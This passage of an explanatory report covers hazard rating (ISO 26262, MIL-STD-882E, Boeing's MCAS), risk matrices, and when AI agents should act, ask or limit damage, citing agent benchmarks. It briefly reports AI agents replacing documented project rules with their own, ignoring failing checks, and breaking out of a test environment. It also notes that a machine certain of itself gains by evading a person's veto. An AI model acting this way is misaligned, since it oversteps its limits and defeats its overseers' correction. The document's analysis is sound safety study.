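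The cruise control could cause a death, so its severity is S3. Water deep enough to lift the tyres is rare, which suggests E2 for exposure. Drivers tend to brake in an emergency, which is the wrong response here, so C3 is reasonable for controllability. These add up to 8, or level B. In a very wet country, exposure might be E3 and the level C, while in a dry country a more optimistic view of drivers would lower the level to A. ISO 26262 therefore gives this gap a middling grade, while the military table gives it the highest, mainly because only ISO 26262 accounts for how rare the situation is. Strictly speaking, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and this cruise control works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

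*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in military projects, partly because the military standard gives little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk. The military standard does rank types of remedy from most to least effective: removing the hazard by design, design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on the last group alone. So if a gap could kill somebody, teaching operators about it should not be the only remedy.

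### How Boeing rated the 737 MAX software

A severity rating is only as reliable as its assumptions, and one of them may be that the operator and the computer understand the task in the same way. The rating for MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, was based on that assumption.

According to findings quoted by AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, Boeing considered before certification what would happen if the MCAS software moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, and classed the effect as "major" in the normal flight envelope. Only the two higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required two more rigorous analyses. One works forward from each component's failure to its effects, and the other works backward from a dangerous outcome to its possible causes. According to AirlineRatings, the lower rating also meant that Boeing didn't test the full 2.5 degrees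 of stabiliser movement in a simulator or examine what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated by mistake, as it did on the Lion Air flight.

The rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in three seconds, which came from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. The NTSB criticised that guidance for letting manufacturers assume a prompt response without clear direction on how simultaneous alerts might affect it. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB recommended that the FAA change how it handles such assumptions. In remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt spoke of a "gap" between the assumptions and what the crews experienced.

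Boeing rated the malfunction's severity as low because it assumed that pilots would correct it within three seconds. Without that correction, the malfunction can destroy the aircraft. Boeing in effect set the pilots' chance of missing the problem, P(N | M, A) in the earlier formula, close to zero. But the Lion Air pilots had no training on MCAS, so they were poorly prepared to make the correction. Because the rating was low, Boeing did not have to do analyses that might have exposed the problem.

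The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a more rigorous analysis could have identified significant problems with the design. That is plausible, but the analysts might have carried the three-second assumption into the stricter analysis. A better safeguard is to rate severity as if the operator did nothing, and to treat the operator's response as a probability, which someone has to test using realistic alarms. ISO 26262 comes closer to this by grading controllability separately, so reviewers can at least see the grade and challenge it.

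Boeing also expanded MCAS during development, so that it worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser further. JATR (2019), a review for the FAA by aviation authorities from several countries, suggested that poor communication may be partly why nobody dealt with the consequences of making a relatively benign system much more aggressive. A hazard rating applies to a particular version of a system and should lapse when the system changes this much.

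### The AI Mismatches method

Developers of AI products often have no hazard rating when they decide what to build. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a method for that stage. They assembled 774 cases: 261 in which AI had caused harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography. They built seven three-by-three matrices from the causes they found.

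Their central matrix compares the performance a developer can realistically expect from a model with the minimum the task requires. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, because people can work out the meaning despite some errors, but not for court transcripts. Another matrix compares expected performance with the severity of errors. Mild, frequent errors may be tolerable, as may severe, rare ones, but a product whose errors are both severe and frequent is likely to do harm. A third covers how hard errors are to detect and correct. For example, a lawyer who drafts a motion with ChatGPT has to check every citation in case it is fake, which can use up the time the tool saved.

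In this method, a "mismatch" is a shortfall in performance, not a difference in understanding, and either can occur without the other. A driver may know that his lane-keeping system is unreliable in rain, so the system performs badly but he has no gap in understanding. Or the system may meet every requirement its designers set for dry roads while he wrongly believes that it works in rain. The method comes closest to addressing understanding in a matrix of how often users expect errors and how well they can tolerate them.

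Two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. One helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a family, and a wrong prediction could contribute to separating a family unjustly or leaving a child in danger. The other identifies families with newborns who might want extra support, which they are free to refuse. If it picks the wrong family, they receive some unnecessary information. The data behind the two systems have many of the same flaws, but the flaws matter much less in the second because the county uses the prediction for something less drastic. A developer who can't close a gap may be able to find a use for the system in which the gap does little damage.

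The evidence for the method is still thin. Saxena and colleagues refined the matrices with about 20 academic researchers, five data scientists and three designers, then applied them to products whose outcomes were already known. It is much easier to place a product in the red corner of a matrix after it has failed than before anyone has built it.

They also judge a product by whether it frequently adds to the risk people faced without it. They therefore discount rare cases, such as a driver following faulty directions off a collapsed bridge, which they say don't usually reduce the overall value of AI. This is close to ranking by expected loss, and someone who ranks by the worst outcome would be less willing to discount the bridge case.

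### Objections to risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that tables like these can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When the severe harms are mostly the rare ones, he argued, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

The military standard's matrix can give a lower rating to the hazard with the higher expected loss. Suppose a programme draws the line between "occasional" and "remote" at one in a thousand. A hazard that would cost $1 million and has a probability of exactly one in a thousand is critical and occasional, so its risk is rated serious. A hazard that would cost $9 million and has a probability of nine in ten thousand is critical and remote, so its risk is rated only medium. Their expected losses are $1,000 and $8,100. Caring most about severity can justify some departures from expected loss,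 but not this one, because the lower-rated hazard is nine times as costly and almost as likely.

The matrix is also ambiguous about what it rates, because it describes each probability level for both a single item and a fleet. For an individual user, the fatal gap in the earlier example is unlikely but possible, so its probability is remote and the risk is serious. Across a million uses, it "will occur several times", so its probability is occasional and the risk is high.

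Risk matrices are useful when engineers don't have good numbers, because a rough grade is better than none. In that case, it makes sense to use a matrix for a first sorting and keep the estimates behind each grade, so that anyone can check hazards near a boundary between grades. When the numbers are good enough to calculate with, there is little reason to use a matrix.

### Catastrophes rated too unlikely to matter

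In Vanderhaegen and Carsten's table, a catastrophe is acceptable if its frequency is "incredible". They point out that designers who accept a risk on this basis may plan no barrier against the event and provide no training for it, so operators have to improvise if it happens.

Some acceptance of this kind is unavoidable. Kaplan and Garrick observe that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, and a designer who had to exclude every conceivable catastrophe could never finish anything. But how the designer arrived at "incredible" matters, because a one-in-a-million chance per use sounds negligible yet means about one catastrophe a year in a system used a million times a year.

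The military standard is stricter. It rates a catastrophic hazard as a medium risk even when the probability is "improbable", its lowest level short of elimination. Training and warnings are never enough for a programme to record the hazard as eliminated. If the risk later proves higher than the designers thought, someone with authority has to accept it again. Vanderhaegen and Carsten describe the usual practice as much more static, with a certified risk analysis reviewed only after an accident or a near miss.

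### When nobody knows the probability

For new AI systems, an estimate of the likelihood of a fatal misunderstanding may be little better than a guess. A record without deaths is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to expect. If a system has had no deaths in n independent uses, the 95 per cent upper limit on its death rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 uses without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the rate of the fatal gap in the example. About 90 per cent of trials of that size would have no deaths from that gap. A tester would need some 300,000 uses without a death to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 100,000.

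Kaplan and Garrick reply that it is when data is scarce that people need probability, which they define as a degree of belief and distinguish from frequency. An analyst can start with a rough belief and revise it with Bayes' rule. This works even for scenarios nobody has thought of, because the fact that none of them has happened yet is some evidence of how likely they are. Kaplan and Garrick also claim that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same figures, which is too optimistic for a new technology. If one expert initially thinks an AI agent will cause a disaster once in a thousand uses and another thinks once in ten million, 10,000 uses without a disaster will lower the first expert's estimate considerably but barely change the second's.

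They also answer critics who distrust any list of scenarios because it is bound to be incomplete. They argue that the alternatives have unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness can't favour one option over another. But the list for one option may be less complete than the list for another. Engineers have had decades to discover how a conventional autopilot surprises people, but very little time to do the same for AI agents.

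The military standard's approach to software is a reasonable fallback in these circumstances. It bases the amount of work on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, and ignores probability. The drawback is that a far-fetched catastrophe requires as much work as a plausible one. An inexpensive test that would tell them apart, such as running an agent many times in a realistic simulation of its environment, may therefore be more urgent than any repair.

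### Harm to people who never agreed

Most of these methods add up harms regardless of who suffers them. Kaplan and Garrick write that a rational person would accept a risk only in return for benefits. The pedestrian killed in Tempe was not using Uber's test car and had not agreed to take part in a test. The military standard requires a representative of the users to concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk in a fielded system. It also requires engineers to consider harm to the public when they look for hazards, but it does not require a comparable representative of the public to concur when somebody accepts the risk.

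One reply is that people impose risks on each other all the time, and no pedestrian has individually consented to ordinary traffic either. If automated cars eventually kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, pedestrians will benefit without riding in one. This is a good argument for a system shown to make pedestrians safer, but a weak one for a system that makes its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe, even if total deaths fall.

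To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to record harm to operators and harm to bystanders separately. Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows this because it lets damage have several dimensions. A regulator could then set a limit on the risk to bystanders that applies however much users benefit. The system's developer is poorly placed to choose that limit because it profits from the use and bears little of the danger.

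## When to act, when to ask and when to limit the damage instead

A system that may have misread a task can go ahead anyway, check with the person first, or work in a way that limits the damage from mistakes. People face much the same choice in conversation and usually make it without noticing.

### How much understanding is enough

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process by which two people establish that one has understood the other *grounding*. Understanding is never perfect, so people aim only for a shared belief that it is "sufficient for current purposes". This standard, the *grounding criterion*, changes with the purpose. A listener needs only the gist of gossip but every digit of a telephone number. In one set of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time.

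Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't just wait for signs of trouble. One of the best kinds is an appropriate reply. If a man asks a woman whether she has a car and she says no, her answer also shows that she understood the question. Giving this evidence takes no extra effort in conversation, but it can cause damage when the listener is a machine that acts. If someone asks an agent to clear out old records, the first sign of how it interpreted the request may be the deletion itself. Listing the records first lets the person check that interpretation, just as repeating a telephone number back lets the speaker check that it was heard correctly.

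People in conversation also try to minimise their combined effort, not just the speaker's. A speaker may give a rough description and let the listener ask about the rest, because composing a perfect one would take longer. An incomplete request to an agent can therefore be sensible, provided the agent asks about what is missing.

How easy it is to check something with another person depends on the medium. Interrupting is easy face to face, but in letters and email each change of speaker is a little like starting again, so people try to do more in each turn. Working with an agent overnight is closer to using email, because a question the agent asks at midnight may stop the work until morning.

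### A rule for asking

A simple rule follows if the harm can be put in money. Let p be the chance that the system has misread the task, H the harm the misreading would cause, r the share of misreadings that a question would remove, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × H. With one, it is p × (1 − r) × H + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × r × H > c

Suppose a question costs $1 of someone's time and removes 80 per cent of misreadings. All the figures in this table are invented.

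| Job | p | H | Loss a question would prevent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a report | 0.05 | $10 | $0.40 | Act |
| Delete a database | 0.01 | $100,000 | $800 | Ask |

The system is five times as likely to misread the reformatting job, but it should ask only about the deletion. A question about the report would be worth asking only if the chance of a misreading were above 12.5 per cent. The system should ask before deleting the database unless that chance is below one in 80,000, so being 99.9 per cent sure that it has understood the request is not nearly enough.

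Asking leaves a fifth of the misreadings uncorrected, so under the rule the expected loss from the deletion is still $200, plus the dollar spent on asking.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research developed a more general rule that includes the option of doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that scanned an email when its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. A designer rates each possible response from 0 to 1, once for a user who wants the service and once for a user who doesn't. The program then weights each rating by the probability of that case and chooses the response with the highest expected value. Here is an example with invented ratings.

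| Response | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar and fill in a meeting | 1.0 | 0.0 |

At a probability of 60 per cent, doing nothing is worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64, asking is worth 0.82 and acting is worth 0.60, so the program should ask. With these ratings, it should do nothing below 37.5 per cent, ask between 37.5 and 87.5 per cent, and act above 87.5 per cent. If the user is busy and an interruption lowers both ratings for asking by 0.2, the two thresholds meet at 62.5 per cent and asking is never the best choice.

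Doing nothing did little harm in LookOut, because a user who wanted the service could click an icon. The simpler rule leaves out the option of doing nothing and is meant for jobs that somebody has already requested. Both rules depend on a good estimate of the probability. LookOut got its estimate from a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Estimating the probability this way is feasible for one well-defined goal, but much harder for an agent that can misread a request in many ways. Horvitz measured how long users spent on a message before they opened the calendar, but he reports no comparison of users with and without the thresholds.

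### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A designer can also build doubt into the way a machine interprets its goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such method, *inverse reward design*, in 2017. Instead of taking the reward function its designer wrote as the definition of success, the program treats it as evidence of the one the designer had in mind:

P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended)

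The middle term depends on the situations the designer was thinking about. The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward function if, in those situations, it would produce behaviour that serves what the designer really wants.

In their example, a designer builds a robot to cross grass and dirt roads, and writes a reward function that favours roads. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer hadn't planned for. The function would have worked equally well on the planned terrain whether the designer regarded lava as harmless or disastrous, so it gives the robot no reason to change its prior estimate of which is true. Suppose the robot gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance, and would lose 100 points in a disaster and 5 by taking a detour. Crossing the lava then has an expected loss of 50 points, so the robot should go round. A robot that followed the written function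 literally would be willing to drive over the lava, because the function includes no penalty for it.

This caution depends on the initial probabilities. If the robot initially gives lava only a 1 per cent chance of being disastrous, the expected loss from crossing is 1 and it should drive straight on. The researchers had their robot plan cautiously by giving extra weight to the less favourable possibilities. This helped it avoid lava in simulations, but could also send it around a harmless puddle the designer never thought to mention.

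### Assistance games

Inverse reward design starts from a goal already written down. In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a year earlier as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", the machine can keep learning about the goal while it works. The two players, a person and a machine, receive the same reward, which depends on something only the person knows, such as how much they value speed over tidiness. The machine assigns probabilities to the possibilities, updates them as it observes the person, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Its available actions include asking a question and waiting.

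Unlike someone whom an inverse reinforcement learning program only observes, the person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the machine, because it will do more of the work if it learns quickly. For example, they may show it an exaggerated version of what they want.

A simple case shows why such a machine would accept correction. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of benefiting the person by 10 and a 10 per cent chance of harming them by 50. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the machine proposes the action first and the person vetoes it whenever it would be harmful, the expected value rises to 9. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 5. If the person catches only a share r of the harmful proposals, the gain from asking is 0.1 × r × 50, which is p × r × H again. Nobody has to program the rule for asking separately,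 because it follows from the machine's uncertainty about what the person wants.

But a machine that assigns no probability to being wrong gains nothing from letting a person veto its proposals, and if the person sometimes vetoes good ones, the machine will do better by its own calculation without the veto. Assistance games also need an accurate model of how people behave. A machine that assumes people always correct mistakes will take silence as approval, even when its user is asleep.

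### When the real goal isn't on the list

Both methods begin with a set of possible goals. If the person's real goal is missing from that set, more evidence can make the machine more confident in a wrong one.

Suppose a machine considers only goals A and B, but the person wants something else. Each thing the person does has a probability of 0.3 under goal A and 0.1 under goal B, so neither goal explains their behaviour well. Yet each observation triples the odds in favour of A, because Bayes' rule compares only the goals it is given. If the two goals start out equally likely, five observations make the odds 243 to 1, and the machine gives A a probability of 99.6 per cent. Asking the person to choose between A and B won't help much, and an open question helps only if the machine can represent the answer.

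One warning sign is that the person's behaviour looks unlikely under every goal on the list. Andreea Bobu and colleagues used this in 2018 with a robot arm that people corrected by pushing it. The robot estimated how well the goals on its list could explain a push, and learned less from pushes that those goals could not explain. This prevents the robot from drawing a confident false conclusion, but doesn't tell it what the person wanted.

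A designer can also reserve some probability for "something else", as Kaplan and Garrick did for unforeseen scenarios. When that possibility becomes likely, the machine can only ask, stop, or stick to actions that do little damage whatever the goal is, because it can't plan for a goal it can't describe.

### Whether agents notice, and whether asking helps

Current AI agents rarely have an explicit list of goals with probabilities attached. Researchers have instead tested whether agents notice that an instruction is incomplete, get the missing information and then do the task better.

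*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on software repair tasks from an established benchmark, including versions with information left out, and found that they struggled to distinguish well-specified instructions from underspecified ones. Newer models may be better at this. But an agent that can't tell the difference has no useful estimate of p, so it will ask too often, too rarely or at the wrong times.

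The evidence that asking helps is much stronger. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Every project began with an incomplete request. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to write the software without further help. A project counted as a success only if it passed every acceptance test.

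| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Request plus answers to questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Questions recovered 62 per cent of the difference in results between the incomplete request and the complete requirements for one model, and 52 per cent for the other. These figures are the closest available to a measurement of r, and they suggest that 0.8 is optimistic. However, one missing requirement was enough to fail a whole project, so the questions may have removed a larger share of individual misunderstandings than the figures show. The conclusion of the deletion example would be the same with an r of 0.5, because a question would still prevent $500 of expected loss.

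GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed only 67 per cent of the projects after asking its questions. Programming was part of the problem, but agents also misunderstood things they had been told. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers about 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

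These were favourable conditions for asking. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recognised the need themselves. The client was a language model with the complete requirements, and another model checked every reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. Real clients forget things, contradict themselves and are sometimes unavailable.

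They may also not know the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. In one task, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments have already gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The agent has to read the logs to discover this, because the owner doesn't know it and asking him what he wants would not reveal it.

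With a full specification, the eight strongest models completed between 61 and 83 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. With only the owner's instruction, they completed between 3 and 28 per cent, a drop of 53 to 67 percentage points for each model. They could submit their work up to four times, and after each failure a simulated user described one problem that the work had caused. Success rates then rose, but no model matched its own result under the full specification.

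The benchmark's initial instructions were unusually poor, never covering more than two of a task's five requirements. In 100 real conversations with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. The benchmark is good evidence that agents miss requirements their users don't know about, but it probably exaggerates how often this ruins ordinary work.

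Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence, as inverse reward design does with a reward function, partly solved the problem. The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt than when they were told to follow the instruction literally. Adding a separate planning stage did not help any of the three models tested with it complete more tasks. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

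A review of 100 failures suggests that asking more questions would not have been enough, because in many cases the agent failed to use information that was already available. In 25 of the failures, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, a check the agent ran showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

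### Needless questions and unread approvals

An agent could avoid some misreadings by asking about everything, but the questions would cost more than the mistakes. If it asked before each of 100 reformatting jobs, it would spend $100 of people's time to prevent four misreadings that would cost $40 in total. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, therefore penalises redundant questions as well as rewarding agents for identifying missing requirements. It argues that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

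Needless questions also make necessary ones less effective. An operator who has approved 99 harmless requests may approve the hundredth without reading it, for much the same reason that the supervisor of a reliable automated car may stop watching the road. Suppose the hundredth request is to delete the database, and habit has reduced r from 0.8 to 0.08. The expected loss that remains after asking rises from $200 to $920. The extra $720 works out to about $7 for each of the 99 harmless requests, far more than the $1 of time each appeared to cost.

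The benchmarks don't capture this effect, because a simulated client never gets tired of answering. They may therefore overestimate how much frequent questions would help a real person.

If an agent about to delete a database asks only "Continue?", a hurried operator has nothing to check. A request that gives the database's name, the number of records and the time a customer last used it may reveal a misunderstanding immediately. These details matter even more when the agent is mistaken about what it is deleting. If it asks "Delete the test database?" when it is about to delete the live one, the operator will probably say yes without noticing the mistake, because the question names the wrong database.

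### Repairing an interpretation

People sometimes discover a misunderstanding only when the finished work looks wrong. They usually rewrite the request and try again. But someone who tells an AI system to make a poster "less childish" doesn't know whether the system will change the colours, the lettering or the pictures, and it may spoil something they liked.

In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam and colleagues propose repairing the system's interpretation of the request as well as its output. The process starts with evidence that the collaborators interpret the request differently, such as a disappointing poster. One collaborator makes a *move* to find or fix the difference, and the other accepts it, rejects it or offers something else. Either may then revise their interpretation. They check the result and repeat until any remaining difference no longer matters for the task, or until they give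 up.

The moves fall into three groups, according to what they change:

- *Situation-level moves* change the information behind an interpretation. The person might explain that people will see the poster from across a school hallway.
- *Process-level moves* change how the system arrives at an interpretation. The person might suggest thinking of a children's museum instead of a birthday party.
- *Frame-level moves* change the interpretation directly, for example by giving readability priority over novelty.

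When people know only that something feels wrong, they should first try to find where their understanding differs from the computer's, for instance by comparing two examples. Once they know the difference, correcting it directly is quicker. A good repair also leaves unchanged the parts that were already right.

In one example, a program writes quiz questions from a textbook, but teachers had found that it didn't always focus on the right material. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the program could show the teacher its criteria for importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher could remove that criterion, ask what a student would need to know to solve a new problem, and give more weight to explanations of cause and effect. The program would then write new questions based on the teacher's input.

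Nobody has tested whether this works better than rewriting the prompt. The framework came from a review of earlier research and more than 200 hours of discussion between two of its authors. Its three worked examples reinterpret problems that users had reported with older systems, and Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that a misunderstanding may not have caused those problems.

The proposal also works only if the interpretation a system displays has some connection with what the system does. Results from Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it can. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the tests for that requirement 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34 to 68 per cent when its explanation was wrong. Asking an agent to explain what it is about to build is therefore a useful check, but an agent can explain a requirement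 correctly and still build the wrong thing.

### Limiting the damage

Asking a question reduces the chance that a misreading will do harm. Backups, reversible actions and narrow permissions don't correct the misreading, but they limit the harm it can do. In the deletion example, suppose a backup lets someone restore the database for $100. The table shows the expected loss, including the cost of asking but not the cost of keeping the backup.

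| | Delete without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | $1,000 | $201 |
| Working backup | $1 | $1.20 |

The backup reduces the loss far more than asking does. With a backup, asking is no longer worthwhile, because it would cost a dollar to save 80 cents. For someone who would otherwise ask, the backup is worth up to $200 per deletion.

This holds only if the backup works. If one restoration in a hundred fails and the data are lost, the expected loss without asking rises to about $11. Asking would prevent about $9 of that loss, so the agent should ask. Testing the backup may be a better use of the operator's time than answering the agent's questions.

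Limiting the damage is most valuable when an agent has misread the task and is confident that it hasn't. Suppose the true chance of a misreading is still one in a hundred, but the agent puts it at one in a million. The agent applies the rule correctly to this wrong estimate and calculates that a question would prevent 8 cents of expected loss and cost a dollar, so it deletes the database without asking. The true expected loss is $1,000 without a backup and $1 with one, however confident the agent was.

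This is likely in practice, because the misunderstanding that leads an agent to the wrong action can also make the action look safe, as when it mistakes a live database for a test copy. Moore's finding that commercial models are overconfident also suggests this. A designer can require the agent to ask before every irreversible action, however confident it is. Somebody will then at least see the request, but they may not read it, and it may describe the action incorrectly.

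Damage limits are also the better choice when the person doesn't know the answer, as in the payment example, or when there is no time to ask. One limit can protect against many different misreadings, including ones nobody has thought of. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it by mistake, however it interprets "clean up". The limit also works if the agent understands the instruction and disregards it, unless the agent gets round the limit, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment.

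Horvitz recommended a milder version of this approach, in which an uncertain system does less but does it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to choose. An agent with an ambiguous request to delete records could move them to an archive for 30 days. This would use some storage, but somebody would have a month to notice if the agent had misunderstood the request.

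Some harms cannot be undone in this way. Restoring a backup can't retrieve a confidential email from the person who received it or heal an injured pedestrian. Refunding a duplicate payment doesn't necessarily cover the bank charges it caused. Backups can also expire before anyone notices an error, as when an agent miscalculates one column of figures for a year and the company keeps backups for only three months. In these cases, somebody has to prevent the action or catch the misunderstanding early.

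Narrow permissions block legitimate work as well as mistakes. If the operator has to approve each exception, the requests become so frequent that people stop reading them. It is usually better to give an agent every permission it needs within a copy of the project and require approval only for moving changes out of that copy.

Limiting the damage also doesn't get the job done. The developer who asked for numbered pages and got one that scrolls endlessly can undo the change in seconds, but still has no numbered pages. If the main loss is wasted work, only a better understanding will prevent it. The same is true of small losses that recur. If a company's agents delete 10,000 databases a year and misread the request in one deletion out of a hundred, the company would spend $10,000 a year restoring the 100 databases deleted by mistake. The backup makes each mistake affordable, but finding out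 why the agents misread the requests could save most of that money.
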